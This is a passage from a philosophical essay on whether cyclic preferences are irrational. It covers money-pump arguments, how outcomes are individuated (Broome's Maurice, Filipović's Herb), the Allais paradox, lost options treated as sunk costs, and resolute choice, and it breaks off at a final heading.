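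A crude version of the case shows how. Suppose the self-torturer prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 100 steps apart, and the lower if they are 100 or more apart. She then prefers setting 0 to setting 199, and she prefers setting 199 only to settings 100 to 198 and those from 299 upwards. She prefers setting 0 to all of those too, so the rule excludes setting 199. By the same reasoning it excludes every higher setting, but it permits any setting from 0 to 198. She can take up to $19.8 million and must then refuse another $100,000 that she would prefer to accept. The rule saves her from torture, but its cutoff falls between settings 198 and 199, which feel the same to her.

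Her project extends over years, so in that sense she values a trajectory and not just a state at one moment, but she doesn't value the moves that make it up. If two histories bring her to setting 50 with $5 million and leave her there for the rest of her life, she doesn't care how she turned the dial. Her cycle also remains if we describe her options as trajectories. She prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at 0, stopping at 2 to stopping at 1, and so on, yet she prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1,000. Her long-term goal gives her a reason to consider her choices together and stop in time, whereas the traveller's love of moving is a reason to carry on.

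## Does counting the journey make the ban on cycles empty?

The traveller who pays to go round in a circle can defend herself by saying that her options are journeys, which she can rank from best to worst. But the man with the shirt tickets could make a similar defence. He prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He might claim that a red shirt chosen over a green one is a different outcome from a red shirt passed over for a yellow one. He would then have four outcomes, which he could rank without a cycle. If any difference can turn one outcome into two, anyone's preferences can be described without cycles, and transitivity does not rule out any of them.

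The philosopher John Broome called this the emptiness problem. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he illustrated it with a man called Maurice, whose preferences seem both cyclic and sensible.

### Maurice stays at home

Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. He doesn't think it cowardly to turn them down for Rome, which he considers a cultured choice.

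With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. But cowardice matters to Maurice, so "staying at home" leaves out something he cares about. Let Hᵣ be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hₘ staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and the cycle has gone. We could give the four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and he would pick the higher number every time.

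Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, also considers what happens to plain "staying at home" in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. There the value of a loosely described option is an average of the values of the more exact ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that staying at home would be cowardly, then with the values above it is worth

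4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p.

Staying home is worth more to Maurice than Rome if p is below 1/3, and less than mountaineering if p is above 2/3. When Rome is the alternative, p is 0, and when mountaineering is the alternative, p is 1. Home has only one place in his ranking for any given p, and he seems to have a cycle because p changes with the offer.

Since Maurice prefers Hᵣ to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity still requires him to prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. He must also prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ. But nobody can offer him either choice. If mountaineering is available, staying at home is no longer Hᵣ, because Rome is no longer the only alternative. He can't choose between Hᵣ and Hₘ either, because both are staying at home and each requires a different trip as the only alternative. The philosopher James Dreier called preferences of this kind non-practical. Maurice can therefore make all three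 of his original choices without violating transitivity, provided that he also has these two non-practical preferences.

### A recipe for any cycle

Filipović takes this reasoning further with a less sympathetic character, Herb. Herb wants only the highest return on his investments, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He says he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but thinks it is a good idea when the alternative is Renault. So he too has four outcomes, with "Fiat rather than Renault" at the top and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" at the bottom.

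The same method works for any set of options. In its most extreme form, it treats each option as a different outcome for each alternative it could be chosen over. With n options there are then n(n − 1) outcomes, two for each pair of options, and no outcome appears in more than one pairwise choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so it would not restrict any practical preferences.

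The recipe would also block the money pump. Gustafsson considers an agent who prefers A⁻ to B but prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". She would refuse to pay in the upfront pump, but only because she cares about the option she would give up by paying.

The traveller doesn't need this recipe, because she describes her options by their routes, not by what else was on offer. If Herb presses the same button and receives the same Fiat share whichever other company is on offer, he can't explain his cycle by saying he values the journey.

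If we count the route as part of each outcome, her preferences between single moves no longer form a cycle. But transitivity still applies to the longer trips that those moves make up. If she prefers each longer trip to the one before, transitivity requires her to prefer the full circle to staying where she is. We can test that preference by offering her the round trip as a package, but we can't offer Maurice a choice that tests his preference for Hᵣ over mountaineering.

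Counting the route therefore doesn't by itself make transitivity empty. But no two events are exactly alike, so someone who wants an excuse can always find some difference in the route. Herb might say that he prefers Fiat to Renault at 10:01, Renault to Volkswagen at 10:02, and Volkswagen to Fiat at 10:03. We could ask him for all three preferences about a purchase at 10:01, but he might then point out that he would press the button with a different finger. Eventually we have to decide which differences count.

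### Two rules for telling outcomes apart

Kogelmann argues that an account of what people choose and prefer should keep the axioms of rational choice plausible but possible to violate. Broome tried to do both by counting two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier and, according to Filipović, requires that it be able to make an outcome better or worse. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Herb doesn't seem to have one, because a Fiat share earns the same return whatever else he could have bought.

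Broome also gives a version of the rule that lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like but requires a rational person to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. Herb could then treat his two ways of buying Fiat as separate outcomes, but he would have to be indifferent between them. Since he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen, he can't be indifferent without violating transitivity. So he is irrational on either version of the rule.

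Under Gustafsson's rule, we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. If anyone who isn't indifferent must prefer one of the two, this gives the same results as Broome's rule, which asks whether rationality permits a preference. But a person might be unable to compare the outcomes. If rationality allowed her to have no view about how they compare, but didn't allow her to prefer either, Broome's rule would count them as one outcome and Gustafsson's would count them as two. A convincing example is hard to think of, because when rationality allows us not to compare two things, it usually also allows us to prefer one.

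The words "makes it rational" may mark a more important difference. Broome seems to be asking for a reason to have the preference, whereas Gustafsson asks only whether anything rules it out. Broome probably didn't intend this difference, because he describes a justifier as "simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference". But Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "makes it rational" has two possible meanings. A preference may be rational because it fits the person's other desires and beliefs, or because those desires and beliefs are themselves justified. If a guest takes a smaller slice of cake out of politeness, the first meaning requires only that her choices fit her wish to be polite, while the second also requires that politeness be appropriate.

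Gustafsson's rule also faces a technical difficulty. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but required indifference may not carry over like this. Perhaps the coffee drinker must be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her, but is allowed to prefer three lumps to one. This is why Gustafsson appeals to the indirect differences between neighbouring cups.

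Both rules lead to the same conclusion about someone who enjoys a train ride. Suppose a woman takes a circular rail tour because she loves looking out of the window. The pleasure is a reason to prefer a day with the tour to a day on the sofa, and nothing requires her to be indifferent between them. The two days are different outcomes, even though she ends both at home.

Now suppose that she sleeps through the tour, remembers nothing of it, and simply prefers to have moved. On Broome's rule, having moved must make her day better or worse to count, and it is hard to see how it could. If it doesn't, she has paid for the outcome she would have had on her sofa. On Gustafsson's rule, we have to ask whether she must be indifferent to having moved. Some people want to have swum in every ocean, and not only for the memories. If they aren't irrational, perhaps she isn't either. But if having swum in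 every ocean can make a life better, Broome might have to say the same about having moved. We can't settle her case with either rule until we decide what it is rational to care about.

Filipović makes this objection with another version of Maurice, who isn't worried about cowardice. He knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. To know whether this feeling is a justifier, we need to know whether it affects the value of staying at home. Filipović argues that we can't know this without already knowing whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings differently. He also asks why feeling silly should count if Herb's hatred doesn't.

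One answer is that Herb supposedly cares only about his return, so by his own standards his hatred shouldn't affect what he buys. If he would accept a lower return to avoid an unpleasant feeling, he has a second aim and is harder to call irrational. But the circularity remains in cases like the woman asleep on the train, where the person really does care and we doubt whether she should.

Dreier had a different worry about Broome's rule, that we might make someone's preferences look rational by crediting him with an unusual extra preference he may not have. Baccelli and Mongin think this counts against Broome's rule, and that if we must have such a rule, we should distinguish outcomes when the agent actually prefers one to the other. But Broome's rule needn't excuse anyone who lacks the extra preference. Suppose a man shares Maurice's three original preferences but doesn't care about cowardice.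 Even if we separate Hᵣ from Hₘ, he is indifferent between them but ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering, so his preferences are still intransitive. For the same reason, the professor can't excuse his swaps by pointing out that other people enjoy swapping.

### Can a follower of Hume keep transitivity?

David Hume wrote in 1739 that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Someone who agrees with him will dislike any rule about what people may prefer. Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preference or pattern of preferences is irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think no single preference is irrational but some patterns are. Many decision theorists are moderate Humeans, since they let people want whatever they like so long as their preferences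 are consistent.

Broome argues that the moderate Humean's position is unstable. If she lets people divide outcomes however they wish, transitivity won't restrict any preference they can act on. To prevent this, she has to say that people must sometimes treat two outcomes as one, or be indifferent between them. But that means it would be irrational to prefer one to the other, whatever else the person prefers, and no Humean can say that. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

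In *Rational Preference* (1996), Dreier tried to avoid this choice by taking non-practical preferences seriously. Maurice can never face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, but he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that more than mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if he would, and intransitive if he would still rather go mountaineering. Dreier also thinks that Maurice must actually care how staying at home compares with the particular trip he refuses, and that he has no excuse if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were cyclic. The transitivity requirement can therefore rule out some preferences without Dreier having to tell anyone what to care about.

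Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for a woman he calls Mauricette. She has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home even when Rome is the only alternative to home.

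The objection works only if everyone must give Maurice's answer to Maurice's question. Mauricette treats Rome, rather than home, as two different options depending on the alternative. From best to worst, she ranks Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome when the alternative is home. So we should ask whether she would prefer Rome to home if she could go without feeling homesick, and she probably would. Mamou anticipates such a change and complains that people would have to examine many imaginary choices before they could claim to be rational, which would be a nuisance but doesn't show that the test is wrong.

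Filipović's more damaging objection is that Herb can pass the test too. He dislikes Fiat only when Volkswagen is the alternative, so he may sincerely say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" is better than Volkswagen. If so, Dreier has to accept Herb's preferences as transitive, along with those of anyone else who has a cycle and suitable imaginary preferences.

Gustafsson turns Maurice's imaginary choice into a real one. He thinks Maurice may rationally care about whether he is a coward, and that the alternative matters only because it determines this. We should therefore replace "home when the only alternative is Rome" with "home without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, for example if he had just come back from a dangerous climb and nobody could call him a coward for resting. If he would still rather go mountaineering, he has a practical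 cycle, and the upfront money pump works on him.

This is a better test than Dreier's because Maurice's answer can count against him. It also shows what is odd about Herb. If we ask him what is wrong with Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, he can only repeat that the alternative is Volkswagen, and we can't remove that feature and offer him the same choice again. Gustafsson would say that rationality requires Herb to be indifferent to such a bare difference, but a Humean can't agree, so she still has no way to condemn him.

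Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently. He argues that decision theory always assumes that the description of a problem includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. If "home" fully describes what matters to Maurice about staying in, his preferences are irrational, and if it doesn't, we were wrong to describe him as having a cycle. Which description is correct is a question for another theory. A moderate Humean, as such, has no view about it, so she doesn't have to accept every redescription.

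Mamou's example is a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But if the first option is described as letting 400 die, they usually prefer the gamble. We can call this inconsistent only if we assume they don't care about the difference between "200 will be saved" and "400 will die".

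Mamou is right that we can't judge consistency before we know what the options are. But as Filipović replies, if the agent's own interests decide what belongs in the description of an option, Herb will insist on including the alternative, and his preferences will be transitive. If something else decides, we need a theory on which some people aren't allowed to care about what they do care about. Mamou leaves open whether that theory would be Humean, so he mostly postpones Broome's problem rather than solving it.

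A Humean who counted only routes could let people value any journey they liked and still require their preferences between whole trajectories to be transitive, so the ban on cycles would still affect which packages they bought. But she has no Humean reason to count only routes. If Maurice cares about the options he refused, she can't tell him that only his route may matter.

### Outcomes that include the act of choosing

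Sen thought the act of choosing often matters to people, and he distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is what the agent ends up with. A comprehensive outcome also covers how she gets it, including the act of choice.

Mamou uses an example from a 1993 paper by Sen. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if she offers you a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one. Your preferences form a cycle if the outcomes are only the pieces of fruit you eat. The cycle disappears if the outcomes include how you came to eat them, because taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one is then a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving her the orange.

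Even if we include the friend's fruit in the end state, your preference can still depend on who made the choice. Suppose she hands you the big apple and insists on eating the small one. You may then enjoy it with a clear conscience, but mind if you had grabbed it, even though each of you has the same fruit in both cases. This preference is about a trajectory, like a preference for walking home along the river.

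In another of Sen's examples, a guest chooses from slices of cake. If there are three, she takes the middle-sized one. If the largest is gone, she takes the smallest, because the middle-sized slice is now the largest on the plate. This violates the contraction property, a condition even more basic than transitivity, which requires that if you choose something from a larger set, you also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Sen used such cases to argue that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

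### Does redescription rescue the axioms?

We could save the contraction property by including in each option's description the slices the guest leaves for others. Taking the middle-sized slice and leaving a larger one is then a different option from taking it and leaving only a smaller one. Baccelli and Mongin object that after this redescription, the smaller set of options is no longer part of the larger one, so the property holds only because it doesn't apply. They think that under a good redescription, the principle and some of the guest's choices should together require the other choices that seemed to violate it.

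They also object that redescriptions are often incomplete, and that people who defend them ignore what decision theorists have already worked out about politeness, regret and similar concerns. They propose developing each redescription into a proper theory and checking whether it still protects the principle. For the cake, they use a theory by Bossert and Suzumura in which a social norm first rules out some options and the guest then chooses from the rest. This theory explains her behaviour well. But politeness rules out the middle-sized slice when it is the largest left, so the contraction property again doesn't apply to that slice.

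They reach a harsher verdict on the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The amounts are in millions of francs, and a ball drawn from an urn of 100 decides what each gamble pays:

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
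| Second choice: riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But the two choices differ only in what both options pay on balls 12 to 100. According to the sure-thing principle, a result that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them, so switching is inconsistent.

A defender of the principle may say that getting nothing on ball 11 is worse in the first choice, because the person would regret having given up a certain 100 million. Baccelli and Mongin answer that someone who takes the safe option may also regret it, if one of the first ten balls comes up and she misses 500 million. If we compare the two options ball by ball and count every regret, the regrets are the same in both choices, so they can't explain why she switches.

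Disappointment works better as an explanation. The riskier option pays 139 million on average in the first choice but 50 million in the second, so getting nothing is a bigger disappointment in the first. Someone who wants to avoid the worst result might then choose as Allais recommends. But how disappointed she is on ball 11 depends on what the other balls would have paid, so this explanation is inconsistent with the sure-thing principle it was meant to save.

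The most successful redescription that Baccelli and Mongin discuss concerns Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, in which people avoid bets whose probabilities they don't know. It redescribes what the person is uncertain about, as well as the results of the bets, and it requires some changes to the standard theory. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such paradoxes have no easy solution. We have to decide whether to defend the principle or the preferences that violate it.

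Their objections don't seem to succeed against the traveller's case. We gave a value to every move she could make, including the reverse ones, so the description isn't obviously incomplete. It also fits the existing mathematics of scores and loops. Most importantly, transitivity constrains her preferences, because those between shorter trips can commit her to buying the whole circle. Baccelli and Mongin ask for this kind of result and don't find it in the case of the cake.

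Filipović doubts that any limit on redescription will succeed. He argues that a limit set by the agent's interests is too weak, and that any other limit needs a further theory to justify it. He suggests giving up fine-grained descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. Transitivity could then apply to Herb when he buys shares but not to Maurice when he chooses a holiday. But we would have to explain why the two domains differ. The natural answer is that Maurice has a good reason to treat the two ways of staying at home differently, which is the sort of judgement Broome's rule already requires.

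In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz thinks that much of this dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they find it useful to assume that utility depends only on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, so they need outcomes to include everything the agent cares about. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory, since someone might have the goal of behaving in just that way.

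Schwarz therefore rejects both Broome's rule and Gustafsson's. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and pays to get it. Under either rule, we have to treat x and y as the same outcome and say that she acts against her own utilities. Schwarz says that she acts exactly in line with her desires, and that any fault lies in the desire.

This seems the better description of the woman who sleeps through her rail tour. She knows that she will end up back on her sofa, she would buy the whole trip as a package, and she gets the one thing she wanted from it. We may call that a foolish thing to want without accusing her of cyclic preferences.

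## May a rational agent care about what it could have had?

The woman who slept through her rail tour wanted something that really happened to her. People also care about things that could have happened and didn't. Suppose Ana misses the free ferry at seven, and the next one, at half past seven, costs a dollar. The view from the boat is an experience along the way, and it is as good now as it was at seven. She could have crossed for free, but that is a fact about an option she has lost, and it doesn't change the crossing.

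Two people can have exactly the same evening even if only one of them could have had it for less. So the lost option isn't part of Ana's trajectory, which contains only the states and transitions that occur. If she spends the crossing annoyed at missing the free boat, the annoyance is part of her trajectory, and she can weigh it against the view. But if she feels no annoyance, thinks the crossing is worth two dollars, and still refuses to pay one dollar because the last boat was free, it is hard to see what she gains by staying on the quay.

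### How a lost option can block the pump

Someone with cyclic preferences can use a lost option to protect himself. Gustafsson credits the idea to Schick, who suggested it in 1986, and to Paul Anand, who made much the same point in 1993. The professor prefers A⁻, the full professorship minus $20, to contract B. But he may also prefer B to a more exact version of A⁻, which is "A⁻ when I could have kept A". If we call this version A*, his preferences are

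A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and B ≻ A*.

In the upfront pump, the professor paid $20 to keep A because he would otherwise have swapped it for B. But now paying gets him A*, because he could have kept A by refusing all three offers. He prefers B to A*, so he declines to pay and swaps A for B at no cost.

The standard pump fails too. There the dean offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B and $20. The professor would refuse the last offer, because buying A back would leave him with A*. He would accept B at the second offer and keep it, so at the first offer he is choosing between keeping A and ending up with B. He prefers A, so he never trades. Without the extra preference, his foresight led him to swap A for C.

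He still has all of his cyclic preferences. If he had started with B and had never been able to get A for free, he would pay $20 for the higher rank. He refuses only when he could have had the same job without paying.

### Why lost options seem irrelevant

Imagine two professors who both hold contract B. The dean offers each A for $20 and will make no more offers. One professor started the afternoon with A, while the other has only ever had B. If accepting would have the same results for both, and so would refusing, separability implies that it can't be rational for one to accept and irrational for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call this principle Consequentialism, although it is different from the moral theory of that name.

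The main reason to accept separability is that a choice can affect only what comes after it. We compare options to decide which one to bring about, and we can't bring about an option we have already lost. Gustafsson concludes that only an agent's preferences between the options still open to her should guide her choice. If we gave up separability, then before advising the two professors we might also need to know every offer they had ever turned down, even those that left no trace in their lives.

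But separability doesn't require anyone to ignore the past. Gustafsson's outcomes include everything the agent cares about, which may include things that have already happened. Suppose a traveller has just done a lap of the coast and would find a second one dull. She can still choose between being home after one lap and being home after two. Her first lap affects how she compares these outcomes, but both are still open to her, so her choice doesn't depend on an outcome she can no longer have.

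The disagreement is therefore about what the description of an outcome may include. If it may include the fact that the professor could have kept A, he can respect separability and still refuse to pay. If rationality requires him to be indifferent between A⁻ and A*, they are the same outcome under Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart, and the money pump works again.

### The lost chance as a sunk cost

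Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the agent to be indifferent to what it could have had, because the lost chance is a sunk cost, a loss the agent can no longer undo. At the last offer in the standard pump, the professor holds B and can buy A, the full professorship, for $20. Whichever he chooses, he can no longer have A for free. Apart from that lost chance, he prefers A minus $20 to B. If he refuses to pay because of the lost chance, he gives up the result he prefers, and refusing won't bring the chance back.

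This may seem to undermine the money-pump argument, according to which the professor is at fault because he could have kept A for free. Gustafsson replies that someone who wants more money is irrational to pay for what she could still keep for free, but may be rational to pay once she can no longer have it for free. Ana can sensibly buy a ticket at half past seven, even if she was foolish to miss the boat at seven.

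The upfront pump doesn't seem to involve a sunk cost. When the dean asks for the $20, the professor still has A and could keep it by saying no three times. Gustafsson therefore considers what the professor would do after declining to pay. Neither of the later offers involves a payment, so he could no longer be pumped, and a wish not to be pumped would give him no reason to refuse them. So he would swap A for B, as before.

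The professor can work out at the start that he won't keep A for free, whether he pays or not. Gustafsson thinks he should therefore treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk. That leaves a choice between A⁻ and B, and he prefers A⁻. If he chooses B only to avoid being pumped, he cares about not being pumped for its own sake, which Gustafsson considers irrational.

This step is harder to accept. Gustafsson counts the payment against the professor because he could have kept A, but also wants him to treat A as lost because he can't rationally keep it. These claims use two senses of "could". The professor is able to refuse three times, but given his preferences he won't. Both claims can be true, since the first is part of a test of his preferences and the second is about what he should do while he has them. Still, someone defending him might say that if the chance to keep A for free can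 be used to show that his preferences are irrational, he may also care about that chance when he chooses.

The argument is about a professor who does not expect to feel humiliated or cheated after paying. If he did, he could count the feeling against A⁻ without caring about the lost option for its own sake, so the defender needs more than an appeal to that feeling.

### The mother's coin

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that a risk someone has already run can rightly affect what she chooses now, even if nothing came of it. As Gustafsson retells Machina's example, a mother has a treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail will get the treat if the coin lands heads, and Benjamin if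 it lands tails. It lands heads, and the mother now prefers giving the treat to Abigail.

To explain preferences like hers, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that an even chance of something good can be worth more than half as much as the thing itself. Suppose that a certain treat is worth 1 to a child, an even chance of it is worth 0.7, and no chance is worth 0. Tossing the coin is then worth 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while giving the treat directly to one child is worth 1 + 0 = 1.

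If the mother ignored the toss once the coin had landed, she would again have one treat and two children who want it. Another toss would be worth 1.4 and handing over the treat only 1, so she would toss again. The same would be true after every toss, so without a limit on tosses, neither child would ever get the treat. She can stop after the first toss because Benjamin has already had his chance.

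Her preference for tossing conflicts with a widely accepted principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance. If two options have equally good results however the coin lands, the principle requires her to be indifferent between them. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, so under this principle she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Abigail the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson think she may rationally prefer the toss, because giving the children equal chances is a natural way to treat them impartially. They leave open whether we should give up the principle or include the chances in our description of the outcomes.

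Gustafsson counts the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. After the coin lands heads, the mother can let Abigail have the treat fairly or let Benjamin have it unfairly. Both outcomes are still open to her, and she prefers the first, so her choice doesn't violate separability.

But the toss was fair only because Benjamin could have won. If the mother may count what could have happened to him, why can't the professor count what he could have had? Gustafsson says in a footnote that Machina shows that the value of an agent's present options can depend on her earlier choices, but not that it can depend on earlier options she didn't choose. The mother chose to toss the coin, whereas the professor never took the free A.

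This distinction helps but isn't enough, because a toss matters to Benjamin only if it could have landed the other way. The more important difference seems to be that the mother has a reason to care. She owes both children fair treatment, and she would wrong Benjamin by ignoring the result. The professor has no duty to anyone to refuse to pay $20. If he had promised his wife never to let the dean exploit him, his case would be much closer to the mother's.

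### Sticking to a plan

Another way to escape is to make a plan and keep to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy, called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. As Rabinowicz explains it, a resolute agent looks at every result she could reach by following some plan, picks one that is worth choosing, and then carries out each step. In the upfront pump, she could plan to refuse all three offers and keep A without paying. One advantage of the policy, according to McClennen, is that resolute agents avoid some kinds of exploitation that agents who rely on backward induction are open to.

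The policy works only if at least one result is worth choosing when all of them are available. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if there is such a result and vicious if there isn't. An agent with a vicious cycle can't pick a plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids the difficulty by assuming that every set of options contains one worth choosing, but a defender of cyclic preferences has to show this.

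A resolute agent must also resist temptation. Suppose the professor faces the standard pump and plans to make two swaps and stop at B. The dean then offers him A for $20. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that the professor refuses because adopting the plan has changed how he evaluates his options. At the start he prefers A⁻ to B, but once he has made the two swaps he considers B the only option worth choosing.

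Gustafsson finds six different accounts of plan-keeping in the literature and rejects them all as answers to the money pump. Four of them need only a sentence each:

- On the Revision Approach, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that she wants to follow it, which doesn't defend the cyclic preferences she gives up.
- On the Constraint Approach, she can't depart from a plan once she has adopted it, but people plainly can break plans that they in fact keep.
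- On the Second-Order Approach, she has a higher-level preference for steadfastness that outweighs her other preferences, but a preference that decides what she does should already be part of her overall preferences.
- On the Conservative Approach, she follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, which doesn't help in the upfront pump because there she does prefer to.

Gustafsson adds that if adopting a plan changes someone's preferences or removes her later options, it is an extra move that the original decision problem doesn't contain. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied were different options. If we attach a large enough penalty to the extra move, it becomes unattractive and the agent faces the original pump again. Rabinowicz disagrees with the more general claim that resolute choice changes the problem. He says a resolute agent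 "is not a robot", since she can still depart from her plan at each step and has to decide not to.

#### Acting against a preference

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent keeps her preferences and acts against them. Suppose the professor plans to refuse every offer in the upfront pump and has already refused two. The dean now offers him C for A. He prefers C but refuses because of his plan.

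Gustafsson objects that the professor's preferences are supposed to take account of everything he cares about. If loyalty to the plan mattered to him, it would already have affected his preference between A and C. Since he still prefers C, he has no remaining reason to choose A.

One could answer that the plan serves the professor's own ends, since he prefers A to A⁻ and would have paid the $20 without it. Gustafsson accepts that this is a good reason to adopt the plan, but not that it is still a reason to follow it at the last offer. By then the plan has already saved the professor from paying. He is choosing between A and C, he prefers C, and refusing it gets him nothing more that he wants.

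This is right about the last offer considered alone. But if the professor can predict that he will reason this way, he can't make the plan, and he pays. Thoma raised a related problem in 2020 for another of Gustafsson's pumps. We might judge someone by the options she has now or by the options she had at the start, and these standards can conflict. If the professor holds B and the dean offers him A for $20, he should accept given his current options, because he prefers A⁻ to B. But given the options he had at the start, he should refuse, because he could have had A without paying.

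Thoma concludes that a money-pump argument can't rely on both standards. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for an agent who conforms to expected utility theory, so if someone's preferences force her to violate one of them, the fault is in her preferences. This is a good reply if rationality requires both standards. But a defender of resolute choice will accept only the second standard, and a defender of separability needs the second standard only to show that being pumped is irrational.

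#### Caring about the plan itself

On the Fine-Grained Approach, the agent doesn't act against her preferences, because she also cares about keeping to the plan. At the last offer in the upfront pump, the professor chooses between "A, having kept to my plan" and "C, having abandoned it". He prefers the first, although he would prefer C to A if he had made no plan.

Describing outcomes this way may make the money pump impossible. An outcome that includes "having kept to my plan" can occur only in a decision problem in which the agent made that plan, so an exploiter can't freely rearrange such outcomes into a new series of offers. Even if the offers are possible, the agent may no longer have the preferences between those outcomes that the pump requires.

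Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. The professor adopted his plan to avoid paying the $20. By the last offer he has avoided paying, so his reason for the plan no longer applies. Leaving the plan aside, he prefers C to A, just as he did when he made it. Gustafsson acknowledges that this is a substantial restriction on what people may rationally want, and that a purely formal theory of decision would not include it.

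The restriction is plausible for a plan to turn down contracts. It is less plausible for someone who has decided to walk the whole coast of Wales and has ten miles left. She may not enjoy those miles, and nobody will know if she takes the bus, but she wants to finish what she set out to do. Gustafsson could say she values having walked the coast rather than having kept to her plan. That may be true, but people often come to value an achievement only because they have decided to pursue it, so the two values are not always easy to separate.

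A person may also keep to small plans so that she can trust herself with larger ones. This reason is compatible with separability because the benefit is still to come. Whether it is strong enough depends on how much her self-trust would suffer, and an exploiter could try offering her more to break the plan.

Rabinowicz has a more moderate proposal, which he calls wise choice. The agent considers only the plans she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and picks the one with the best result. If the professor knows he can hold out for an afternoon, he may plan to refuse all three offers, but if he knows he can't, he has to choose as backward induction recommends. Rabinowicz thinks the ability to keep to plans is desirable but not required. It varies from person to person and usually weakens over longer periods.

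Wise choice is good advice, and it lets some people with cyclic preferences avoid being money-pumped. But an escape that depends on self-control doesn't show that the preferences themselves are rational, because two professors could have the same cyclic preferences and only the one with more self-control would keep his money.

### Do money pumps assume agents without memory?

The forum writer who complained that money pumps assume agents without memory was objecting to separability. His planner refuses any trade that would complete a money pump. She may sometimes have to choose an option she likes less, but she is satisfied with where she ends up.

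Separability is compatible with a perfect memory. The professor may remember all the offers he has refused and use them to predict what the dean will do next. He may also remember promises, debts and pleasures, and care about them. But he must not treat a lost option as a reason in itself. The writer's real complaint, which McClennen shares, is that this restriction is too strong.

One reply in the discussion was that the case without memory is a toy problem, useful because it isolates the preferences. If an agent avoids losses only because she remembers her plan and never meets an offer she hadn't planned for, we learn something about her circumstances, but not whether it makes sense to describe her as ranking outcomes. This seems fair, though it concedes that the pump alone doesn't settle how a planner should behave.

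Another participant agreed that separability is false. He argued that in some decision problems an agent succeeds only if she gives weight to branches she is no longer in, as though choosing for the versions of herself who ended up there. A simple case would be a woman who bets with a friend on a coin toss and loses. If nobody can make her pay and she will never see the friend again, she does better to keep the money, considering only what can still happen. But the friend would not have bet with her if he had expected her to do that.

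Such cases show that an agent can benefit from being someone who doesn't follow separability. They don't show that she has a reason to pay once she has lost, unless she cares about honesty or about the friend. The argument for resolute choice has the same gap, since a policy that is good to have may require a step that looks pointless when the time comes. This will trouble only people who think we should assess single choices rather than whole policies.

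A third participant thought that preferences must be acyclic almost by definition. He added that someone may like going in cycles, but then she prefers the movement and not the state.

### What this means for someone who enjoys moving

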